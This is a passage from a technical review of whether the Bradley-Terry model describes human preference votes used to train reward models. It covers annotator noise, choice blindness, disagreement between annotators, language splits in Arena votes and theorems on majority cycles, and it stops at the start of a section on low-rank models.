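The most direct evidence comes from human comparisons of summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Many compare two summaries of the same post by the same model. Bakshi and colleagues gave each summary a single hidden quality across all its comparisons, and tested whether votes between two summaries from one model were more lopsided than those summaries' other comparisons implied. They also let the spread of quality vary by source, because large quality differences between samples could otherwise look like a high multiplier. They used comparisons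 between a human-written summary and a model's as the reference group.

The multiplier for two samples from one model was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24) across all 177,467 comparisons. It was 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08) in the training split, which contains most of the data that OpenAI's reward models learned from, and 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18) in the validation splits. A stable effect should not be larger in the combined data than in either part, although the combined result alone would support the hypothesis. Other results from the same fit also conflict with Arena's. Different sizes of one model had a multiplier of 0.89, and pairs of summaries with more similar meanings had less decisive votes.

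The estimate also depends on how many random draws the simulation uses to average out the hidden qualities. When Bakshi and colleagues used eight times as many draws, the multiplier for two samples from one model stayed at 1.16, but the multiplier for models from different families rose from 1.04 to 1.15. This removes nearly all of the contrast between near-copies and other pairs of model-written summaries. In trials on artificial data with known multipliers, the method's errors were about half as large as the effect being measured. Bakshi and colleagues call the result inconclusive for pairs sampled from one model.

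## Whether annotator noise depends only on the difference in quality

BTL assumes that how often people pick the better of two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. If two pairs have the same gap, people must pick the better response equally often in both, even if one pair is two short jokes and the other is two long proofs. Reward learning usually also assumes that each judgment is an independent random draw, so an annotator who sees a pair again should pick each response with the same probability as before, whatever they chose the first time.

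Arena's votes on near-copies suggest that equal gaps in quality between language models don't always produce equal odds. A single annotator with a fixed ranking of three responses can break BTL's product rule in a similar way. Suppose A is one point better than B, B is one point better than C, and each point normally multiplies the odds by 4. C is obviously incomplete, so the annotator picks B over C at 4 to 1 and A over C at 16 to 1. But B's only fault is a wrong dose buried in a long paragraph, which the annotator often misses, so A beats B at only 2 to 1. Under BTL, these odds multiply, so A should beat C at 8 to 1, or 89% of the time, but the annotator picks A 94% of the time.

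### Close in quality or hard to tell apart

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this problem by adding two terms to BTL for each pair:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B), \qquad \beta_{AB} \ge 0.$$

$R_A$ is the score that A would get from someone who had taken in all the relevant evidence. The multiplier $\beta_{AB}$ measures how strongly the real difference affects the choice, and the default $\eta_{AB}$ is a bias towards one response that is unrelated to that difference, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. BTL is the special case with no defaults and the same $\beta$ for every pair.

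The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which gathering information takes effort. An annotator weighs the value of choosing correctly against the effort of reading closely, which is $\kappa$ per unit of information. For any given state of the evidence, the best strategy makes the log-odds equal to a constant plus the difference in value divided by $\kappa$. Doubling $\kappa$ therefore halves the effect of that difference on the log-odds. This result doesn't directly give the overall win rate for a pair, so Xing uses it to motivate the formula, not to prove it.

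A nearly even vote can then come from a small gap in quality or from a large gap that people rarely notice. If $\beta = 1$ and the real gap is 0.2, the better response wins 55% of the time. It also wins 55% of the time if the gap is 4 and $\beta = 0.05$. BTL gives both pairs the same small score gap, even though one response is much better in the second pair. Xing worries that the flaws that matter most for safety may also be hard to notice, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading.

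When $\beta$ varies between pairs, BTL can even rank responses in the wrong order. In an example of Xing's, the real scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. This table uses one of the settings Xing considers and adds the best BTL fit when each pair gets the same number of votes:

| Pair | Real gap | $\beta$ | Actual win rate | BTL prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
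| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Most people prefer A to each of the others, but BTL ranks B first. The fit has to match each response's total wins, and B beats C so often that B's total exceeds A's. This could happen if B mentions the fact that exposes C's error and A doesn't.

Some distortions don't violate the product rule. If annotators like concise answers more than they should, the default for each pair may equal the difference between two bonuses, one per response. If $\beta$ is also constant, BTL fits perfectly, but its scores combine real quality with the bonus for concision. Passing a test of BTL therefore doesn't show that the scores measure what the developer wanted.

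### What votes alone cannot settle

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.4. A could be better by one point, with $\beta = 0.4$ and no default, or B could be better by one point, with $\beta = 1$ and a default of 1.4 in favour of A. More generally, Xing proves that for any set of real scores and any multipliers, some defaults reproduce the win rates exactly. If there are no defaults, the majorities give the right order for each compared pair, but the sizes of the real gaps remain unknown.

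An analyst needs outside information, such as the family labels that Bakshi and colleagues fixed before looking at any votes. A larger reward model or more votes of the same kind wouldn't help, and a model that allows cycles would only learn the win rates more accurately.

Low attention also makes votes less informative even when the analyst knows $\beta$. To decide which of two responses is better with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, when the real gap is $\delta$ in one direction or the other, any method needs at least

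$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

votes. For a 5% error and a win rate of 52.5%, this is 324 votes. Halving $\beta$ quadruples the minimum to about 1,300, and if $\beta$ is zero, no number of votes is enough. Giving annotators more time or tools to check facts may therefore be worth more than hiring more of them.

### Xing's test on Arena votes

Xing looked for violations of the product rule in a release of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 language models. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models, enough for 43 independent checks. Xing then split the observed log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds weighted by votes. In 2,000 simulated datasets where BTL was true, the remainder averaged 2.5% and reached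 4.2% or more in only 0.8% of them.

Xing calls the remainder cyclic, but it includes any departure from the product rule, even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. It is also small, since after allowing for sampling noise, BTL loses about 0.0013 bits per vote compared with the true win rates, where a 50/50 vote contains one bit. If ties count as half a win for each side, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

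The test rejects BTL for these pooled votes but can't show that limited attention is the cause, because pooling over prompts and voters can produce the same pattern. Splitting the votes by subject gives only weak evidence for limited attention. The remainder exceeded its chance level most for coding prompts (8.1% against 4.5%), less for creative prompts (4.1% against 2.9%), and not at all for mathematics. Xing expected the largest excess for coding because code is hard to evaluate, but even that excess isn't significant (p = 0.088), and mathematical answers also take effort to check.

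### Near-copies and limited attention

The multipliers for related models on Arena are all above 1, so votes between them are further from even than their scores imply. Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention predicts the opposite, a low $\beta$ and votes closer to even, because two versions of one language model ought to be hard to tell apart. They favour the explanation based on shared errors, and note that psychology experiments had found as early as the 1960s that people are better at telling similar options apart.

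This counts against the idea that similar pairs are hard to judge, but not against Xing's formula, which allows any pair to have a high $\beta$. Similar answers may be easier to compare because a reader can skip what they share and look at the one paragraph that differs. Ties could also explain part of the result. Voters who notice no difference may choose a tie, so the decisive votes come mostly from people who did notice one. Near-copies do tie more often, but their multipliers stay above 1 when ties count as half-wins, so ties can't explain the whole result.

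### What response times and gaze add

Votes alone may not distinguish a pair of responses that are close in quality from a pair whose difference is hard to see, but other measurements might. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference is known, unlike the difference in quality between two responses.

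The effect of the gap on choices varied sixfold between people. When the options differed by one step, the least sensitive person chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. This variation could reflect eyesight or effort as much as attention. Pooling these people's choices can break the product rule if different people judge different pairs.

A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Gaze was related to the default term. At the same gap, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it. But people may look longer at the bar they are about to choose, so gaze may not have caused the choice.

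*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) relates response time to the difference in value between two options. One parameter describes how strongly that difference affects a person's speed, and another describes how fast the person is in general. The model then estimates preferences from choices and response times together.

Response times are harder to interpret for language model outputs than in the bar experiment. The difference between the bars was always visible, but an annotator who misses a false claim may choose quickly and confidently. A fast choice could therefore mean either that the difference in quality is large or that the annotator overlooked it. Longer outputs also take more time to read. Annotation platforms could easily record response times, but the bar experiment doesn't show that these times would identify the flaws people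 miss.

### Learning the curve from the data

Sometimes the noise depends only on the score gap, but the logistic curve has the wrong shape. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) addresses this case by estimating the curve along with the scores, requiring only that the curve never falls as the gap grows and that it is symmetric between the two sides.

The method alternates between fitting the scores and adjusting the curve. It fits the scores using the current curve, which is logistic in the first round. It then holds the scores fixed, sorts the pairs by score gap and adjusts the curve to the observed win rates. Where a larger gap has a lower win rate than a smaller one, it replaces both rates with their average. For example, if three pairs with increasing gaps have win rates of 60%, 58% and 70%, the adjusted rates are 59%, 59% and 70%. It then joins these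 points with straight lines. Too many rounds overfit the data, so Yamasaki chooses the number of rounds by cross-validation.

Such a curve can level off at 90% instead of approaching 100%, so it could describe an annotator who picks at random on a fifth of the pairs. It could also describe one who errs a quarter of the time, however large the difference in quality. Where the curve is flat, different scores can give the same win rate, so Yamasaki ranks items by their Borda scores.

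The tests on real data use results from Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis, not human preferences. For football and baseball, with 20 and 30 teams, the learned curve predicted unseen pairings better than BTL only when few pairings were available for training. In simulations, gains of this kind came from avoiding overfitted BTL scores, not from correcting a wrong curve. For tennis, with 457 players, the improvement held over a wider range of training sizes, which could mean that BTL's logistic curve was wrong. The rankings improved in most cases, partly because the method treats two competitors as tied when it has too little data to separate them.

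*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains the model without specifying the curve, because a wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards. The method still assumes that one number captures everything about a comparison that affects the choice.

A flexible curve can't account for noise that varies between pairs with the same gap in quality. It could fit the example with the wrong dose, where A's lead over C is the largest. But no increasing curve fits Xing's reversed ranking, in which A beats B but A's lead over C is smaller than B's lead over C.

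### Whether a repeated judgment is a fresh draw

Agreement of 68% when people repeat judgments after three days is consistent with BTL. An annotator who picks one response 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would agree with themselves 68% of the time. Retesting single pairs can reveal randomness within individuals, but it can't show that the randomness violates BTL.

The rate at which annotators agree with themselves also can't show how the randomness is spread over pairs. They would agree with themselves 68% of the time if they had an 80% chance of choosing the favourite in every pair, or if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. A third judgment wouldn't distinguish these cases, since all three judgments would agree 52% of the time in both. Four judgments would all agree 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. Detecting that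 difference would take about 1,800 pairs, each judged four times.

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was far smaller. Treating its 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%. People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. BTL predicts this if stronger preferences reflect larger score gaps, but chance could easily explain the difference. The team still trained and tested its reward model only on strong preferences, which removes noisy labels but also the close comparisons needed to see how choice probabilities change near an even split.

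People can answer fairly consistently when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact rating is harder than choosing the same response twice, but judging similarity doesn't require a preference.

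### Choices people don't remember making

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly replace what a person chose and see whether the person objects. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran one with 50 online participants, who each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After four of these choices, the next page showed the rejected response as if the participant had picked it and asked them to justify the choice. Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% interval 86% to 94%).

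One participant had chosen an answer that explained why the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. Shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But this kind of acceptance was not the most common reaction:

| Content of the justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Fit the original choice | 34.5% |
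| Fit the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

The justifications that fit the original choice suggest that some people still had that preference in mind. They may have overlooked the change, or noticed it and not bothered to complain. Participants saw only one response on the page, without its label, so they had to remember the other one. Language models sorted most of the justifications into these categories, with some manual checks.

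The experiment shows that people often fail to notice when a system misreports their choice. Nobody judged a pair twice, so it doesn't show that people would choose differently if they saw the pair again. An undetected swap isn't a preference cycle, and an annotator whose choices fit BTL exactly could miss every swap. The experiment would bear more directly on BTL if the swaps changed later choices, as they did in earlier studies with faces, because repeated judgments would then depend on what people believed they had chosen before.

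Wu also flipped 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF to see how unreliable labels affect a small reward model. The model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs when Wu flipped the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, compared with 23% when Wu flipped those with the largest. The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict the effect on the reward model. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas annotators still get some hard comparisons right.

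### Preferences that people form on the spot

Survey researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no opinion but replies anyway. A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human feedback for language models contains many of both, especially on questions about values. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

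They looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, where people rate responses, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 were (36%). One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

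Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave different ratings to the same prompt and response. They labelled 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends partly on whether the content gives people a reason to have a preference, so the finding that inconsistent ratings of greetings are non-attitudes is nearly true by definition.

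These are ratings, not choices between two responses. A person who uses the scale more generously one day may rate both responses 30 points higher and still prefer the same one. The analysis therefore shows that ratings are unstable, but it can't show how often choices would change or whether they violate the product rule.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise that averages out. But people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators may favor strict annotators as well as careful ones. Removing any large group would also reverse some close majorities.

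Random-utility models such as BTL are meant to describe unstable choices, because they let perceived value vary from one judgment to the next. If an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts, BTL represents this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable for constructed preferences, but they object that BTL can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from choices that depend on wording and order. Pure guessing would do limited harm, since it pulls the score gap towards zero. Choices that consistently favour a superficial feature are worse, because BTL can fit them well and give higher scores to outputs with that feature.

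Whether people read or listen to the responses can also change which one they prefer. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had different groups read or listen to the same pairs of responses to 100 prompts, with about nine people in each group rating each response. The two groups' average ratings favoured the same response on only 53 prompts, which is no better than chance. Some of this disagreement is sampling noise, and the groups agreed more often when the differences were larger. But the effect of the medium varied between prompts more than chance would explain.

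Readers also needed a larger difference in ratings than listeners before naming a winner. When people chose a winner instead of a tie, their ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 42 points for text and 28 for audio. The same difference in ratings therefore doesn't imply the same chance of choosing a winner for text and audio. A reward model trained on text comparisons could be wrong about spoken responses even if BTL fits each kind of data separately.

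Voters' standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines a rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena. It attributes to voters the part of the rise that measured changes in prompts, models and the interface don't explain, though unmeasured changes could account for some of it. If voters did become harder to please, two unchanged models would get fewer decisive votes, but the odds of one beating the other in those votes could stay the same.

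## Disagreement between annotators

Most preference datasets pool the choices of many people, who may want different things from a response. As in the earlier example with code, fiction and advice, the pooled choices can violate BTL even if each person's choices fit it. A pooled win rate is an average of probabilities, and averaging probabilities doesn't preserve the product rule for odds.

### Mixtures of BTL populations

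Suppose everyone agrees that response A is 3 points better than C on the BTL scale. Half the annotators think B is as bad as C, and the other half think B is as good as A:

| Annotators | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half (score gaps 3 and 0) | 95.3% | 50% | 95.3% |
| Second half (score gaps 0 and 3) | 50% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Pooled | 72.6% | 72.6% | 95.3% |
| BTL, given the first two pooled rates | 72.6% | 72.6% | 87.6% |

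The pooled odds are 2.65 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, so BTL predicts 7 to 1 for A over C. The actual odds are 20 to 1, because the annotators agree on that comparison. None of them puts B above A or below C, and they disagree only about where B falls between the two.

A mixture of BTL populations fits a single BTL model only in special cases, such as when all groups have the same scores, or when two groups of equal size have exactly opposite scores, which makes every pooled win rate 50%.

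Larger disagreements can produce a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, and each group gives its first, second and third choices scores of 4, 2 and 0. A beats B 88.1% of the time in the first and third groups but only 1.8% of the time in the second, which averages to 59.3%. B beats C, and C beats A, at the same average rate.

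The cycle depends on strong preferences. If neighbouring scores differed by 0.5 instead of 2, each majority would be only 50.5%. The cycle also depends on the groups being similar in size, and disappears if any group contains more than 44% of the annotators.

### How often people disagree about responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured disagreement in two datasets with several judgments per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the ratings gives each person's preference. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them reported ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs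 and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred the first response and at least one strongly preferred the second. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

BTL also predicts frequent disagreement, so these rates don't show that annotators want different things. If four interchangeable annotators each pick the better response 80% of the time, they will split on 59% of pairs. A 20% error rate is plausible because the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply roughly that.

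Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement comes from differences in taste. They read samples of diverging pairs and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common were:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the response should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
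| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The labels are plausible, but they are guesses about other people's reasons. The sample also contained only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Many pairs on which they agreed probably also differ in length or format, so such a difference doesn't show why annotators disagreed.

Standard reward models reflect these splits poorly, whatever their cause. Zhang and colleagues found that the models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs where annotators diverged as on pairs where they agreed.

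### How much of the disagreement is systematic

If two annotators have different tastes, they should repeatedly disagree in the same direction. Testing this requires data that links each judgment to a person, or at least to a kind of person.

In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares their labels. The two experts gave different labels to 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. Jha found a similar rate, 8.5%, between the creators of MT-Bench and the experts they recruited.

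Jha treats these reversals as a difference between the groups, but random error could produce them. Suppose all four annotators are interchangeable, and each picks the better response 80% of the time. Ignoring ties, the two groups would pick opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where the two annotators within each group agreed.

The win rates of the six language models that wrote the responses are better evidence of a systematic difference. Using crowd workers' labels instead of experts' changed these win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. The two groups therefore seem to favour slightly different models. The effect did not change the order of the six models, but Jha estimates an 86% chance that it would change the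 order of ten models spread over the same range.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is. It finds that most are reliable and gives less weight to the votes of a tail of people who are not. Using these weights in DPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.7% to 41.1%. The improvement seems to support the view that much disagreement is error, though it doesn't show that the votes with less weight were mistakes. Someone with unusual but stable tastes would also get a low reliability score, and AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge.

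Forced choices create another ambiguity, which *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) investigates. Suppose people must choose between two responses, A and B, and 60% choose A. Perhaps 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. Or perhaps 20% prefer A, and the other 80% see no difference and choose at random. Both cases produce the same votes, but nobody prefers B in the second. Allowing ties would help distinguish the two cases.

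The newer Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces, could provide a stronger test. It has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to check whether someone's tastes are stable. Its responses were also sampled to differ from one another, because language models' default responses were too similar to reveal many of the ways people's preferences differ.

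### Arena votes in different languages

Public Arena data doesn't identify voters, so researchers have split the votes by the language and subject of the prompt. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages and concludes that a single BTL ranking hides groups with coherent but conflicting preferences.

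Several of their headline figures are weak evidence for this. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against someone else's opposite vote on the same pair of models. But 72% would cancel if every pair split 64 to 36, and BTL allows such splits whenever two models are fairly close. They also say that the top model on Arena's website has only a 53% chance of beating the 50th, based on a 50-point gap, but on Arena's scale that gap gives a 57% chance. In their own BTL fit, the top model leads the 48th by 252 points, which gives it an 81% chance of winning.

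Moondra and colleagues also fitted separate rankings to hundreds of groups of votes, such as all votes in Thai or all votes on Arabic creative writing. These rankings predicted their own groups' votes much better than the global ranking did. However, they tested each ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to, and the smallest groups had only about 50 votes for up to 52 models. BTL can fit almost any result with so little data. Scores were less spread out for random groups of votes than for language groups, but this rules out overfitting only if the random groups were equally small.

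The paper reports that five of these rankings cover 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote is covered if at least one of the rankings gives the actual winner a high enough probability. High coverage is too easy to achieve, because two rankings in opposite orders, each with wide gaps between scores, would cover every vote even if all voters chose at random.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, used a method that doesn't assume BTL, the maximal lottery. It picks a model at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other model beats the pick more than half the time on average. On pooled Arena votes, the lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model had a majority against it. Khalaf and colleagues then split the votes into four language groups and looked for the lottery with the best result in its worst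 group. That lottery spread its picks over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. They prove that a model that didn't lose to any rival in any group would be an optimal pick by itself, which implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost to some model in at least one language group.

Sampling noise could explain some reversals of this kind. Even a real reversal wouldn't necessarily mean that voters disagree. A model may write better English than Arabic, and speakers of both languages may judge it by the same standards. A single score per model would still be wrong in that case, because the model's quality varies by language. Without voter identities, Arena's data can't separate differences in a model's quality from differences in what voters want.

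### When majority cycles become near-certain

A theorem appears to show that reward models must fail once there are enough responses. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever response the majority prefers. If no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. The theorem then makes four assumptions:

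- Each annotator has a strict ranking of all $n$ responses, with no ties or personal cycles.
- There are at least three annotators, and their number stays fixed as $n$ grows.
- Each annotator draws a ranking independently from what Liu and colleagues call the Luce model. Every response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$. The annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, and so on.
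- All weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, however many responses there are.

Under these assumptions,

$$P(\text{some majority cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where the positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the number of annotators and the bounds on the weights.

This follows from dividing the responses into separate triples. In the Luce model, how an annotator orders one triple is independent of how they order another. Because the weights are bounded, each triple has at least some minimum chance of forming a cycle. With three annotators and equal weights, that chance is 1 in 18. A set of 240 responses gives 80 triples, and the probability that none forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{80}$, or about 1%.

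Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, reward models cannot accurately represent human preferences. But the third assumption undermines this conclusion, because the rankings it describes, built one pick at a time, obey BTL exactly for every pair. The theorem therefore describes a population whose majority preferences never form a cycle. Cycles appear only because the majorities come from a small sample of annotators. If three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the majorities of three annotators form a cycle 2.5% of the time. With 101 annotators, the rate is below 0.1%.

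Adding responses makes a cycle likely because there are more triples in which one can occur by chance. 100 responses form 161,700 triples, and only one of them has to be cyclic. The weights also get closer together, because their range is fixed. If 100 responses have weights spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 4, the odds between neighbouring responses are only 1.014 to 1, so the majority vote of three annotators is almost a coin toss.

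The theorem still matters for developers who collect majority labels from a few annotators on many responses to one prompt. Those labels will probably contain cycles that no reward model can reproduce, even if BTL describes the population perfectly.

It is also doubtful that people's rankings follow the Luce model. In that model, knowing that someone prefers the shorter of two responses doesn't help predict their choice between two other responses, but it should help if people have consistent tastes in length. Such tastes can also prevent cycles in majority preferences. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each annotator prefers whichever is closer to their own ideal length. Then the majority preferences of an odd number of annotators never form a cycle, however many responses there are, according to a result the economist Duncan Black published in 1948.

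Other structures, such as the three groups with rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, create cycles that persist with any number of annotators. Liu and colleagues ran a simulation that randomly set the share of annotators holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, with every combination of shares equally likely. About 6% of the combinations gave a cycle. Real shares may be distributed very differently. Majority cycles were much rarer in the Arena votes discussed earlier, though those votes compare whole models rather than responses to one prompt.

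### What pairwise votes cannot reveal

Two populations can rank models very differently and still produce identical pairwise win rates, so an analyst who sees only the win rates can't tell them apart. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, A to F. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. The second population has ten groups of equal size, with rankings arranged so that each pair again splits 60 to 40 in favour of the earlier letter. These win rates violate BTL, which would require A to beat C 69% of the time, given that A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time.

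The difference matters to someone who tries only the top three models on a leaderboard, A, B and C. In the first population, these are the three worst models for 40% of people, whereas in the second, everyone's favourite is among them.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition for leaderboards called local stability. For each $k$, at most a fraction $1/k$ of users should prefer any given model outside the top $k$ to every model in it. They tested BTL rankings on simulated users based on Arena votes. Each of the 20 largest prompt categories formed a group, and each user's ranking was a random variation on that category's BTL ranking of the top 20 models. When users in a group differed little, the overall BTL ranking failed the condition at $k = 4$ and $k = 5$. It failed only at $k = 5$ when they differed moderately, and never when they differed a lot. Failing at $k = 5$ means that more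 than 20% of simulated users preferred one lower-ranked model to all of the top five. The simulation assumed that voters form such groups and did not test whether real voters do.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a more general limit on pairwise data. They use Thurstone's model but let a person's utilities for different items be correlated, with means $\mu_i$ and covariances $\sigma_{ij}$. A positive correlation between two items means that people who like one more than average tend to like the other more than average too. The pairwise win rate is

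$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_{ii} + \sigma_{jj} - 2\sigma_{ij}}}\right).$$

For three or more items, infinitely many combinations of utility means and covariances produce the same win rates for every pair, because there are more unknowns than win rates. Choices depend only on differences between utilities, and multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant changes nothing. With three items, that leaves two differences in means and three variances and covariances of the differences, minus one for the arbitrary scale. This makes four unknowns, but there are only three pairwise win rates. With $n$ items, there are $n - 2$ more unknowns than win rates, even with unlimited votes.

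Asking people to pick the best of three supplies the missing information. Suppose three responses have the same average utility and the same variance, so that every pair splits 50–50, and C's utility is independent of the other two:

| Correlation between A and B | Each pair | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50–50 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 42.8% |
| 0 | 50–50 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
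| −0.8 | 50–50 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 26.6% |

When the same people like both A and B, the two responses split those people's votes, so C wins more often than it would if A and B appealed to different people. Debreu's example with near-identical options shows the same effect.

In general, best-of-three choices and pairwise choices together give the probability of every ranking of three items. People who prefer $j$ to $k$ either rank $j$ first or have the ranking $i, j, k$, so

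$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is best of the three}).$$

The six rankings of three items have five free probabilities, which is enough to determine the four unknowns. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, then extend the result to more items by combining overlapping triples.

They prove that any method needs at least on the order of $n^2$ choices, because each pair must appear in enough triples. Their own method matches that growth in $n$, but the number of choices its guarantee requires also grows with the 24th power of $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three items. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use when some rankings are rare.

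In tests, the method used a person's ranking of four items to predict their choice between two others. On artificial data where only the correlations were informative, best-of-three training reached 79% accuracy, while both pairwise training and a model with independent utilities stayed at 50%. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, best-of-three training usually beat pairwise training, by up to five percentage points, but it was barely better than the model with independent utilities. Its best result was 68% against 66% on one of the sushi datasets. Nobody appears to have run this test on human choices between language model responses.

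According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue in work on DPO that pairwise choices may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences when the dataset doesn't record which group each annotator belongs to. They also propose collecting three-way feedback.

If a person's preferences are stable, several of their pairwise choices can supply the same information. Someone who picks A over B and A over C has in effect named A as the best of the three. The limit applies to win rates without a record of who cast which votes, so keeping annotator identities may be an easier solution than changing the question. Jha could compare groups of annotators in only two of four datasets, because PRISM has only one participant per conversation and the published version of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined contained averaged ratings with no record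 of who gave them.

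## Low-rank models of comparisons between responses

When win rates violate the product rule, one score per response cannot reproduce them. Estimating every win rate separately would, but it takes far more votes than developers collect. Low-rank models are a compromise that gives each response a few numbers instead of one and computes the log-odds for each pair from those numbers. Researchers have proposed these models for reward modeling because they can represent cycles. But people's choices may also violate the low-rank assumption, just as they may violate BTL.

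### The log-odds matrix and its rank

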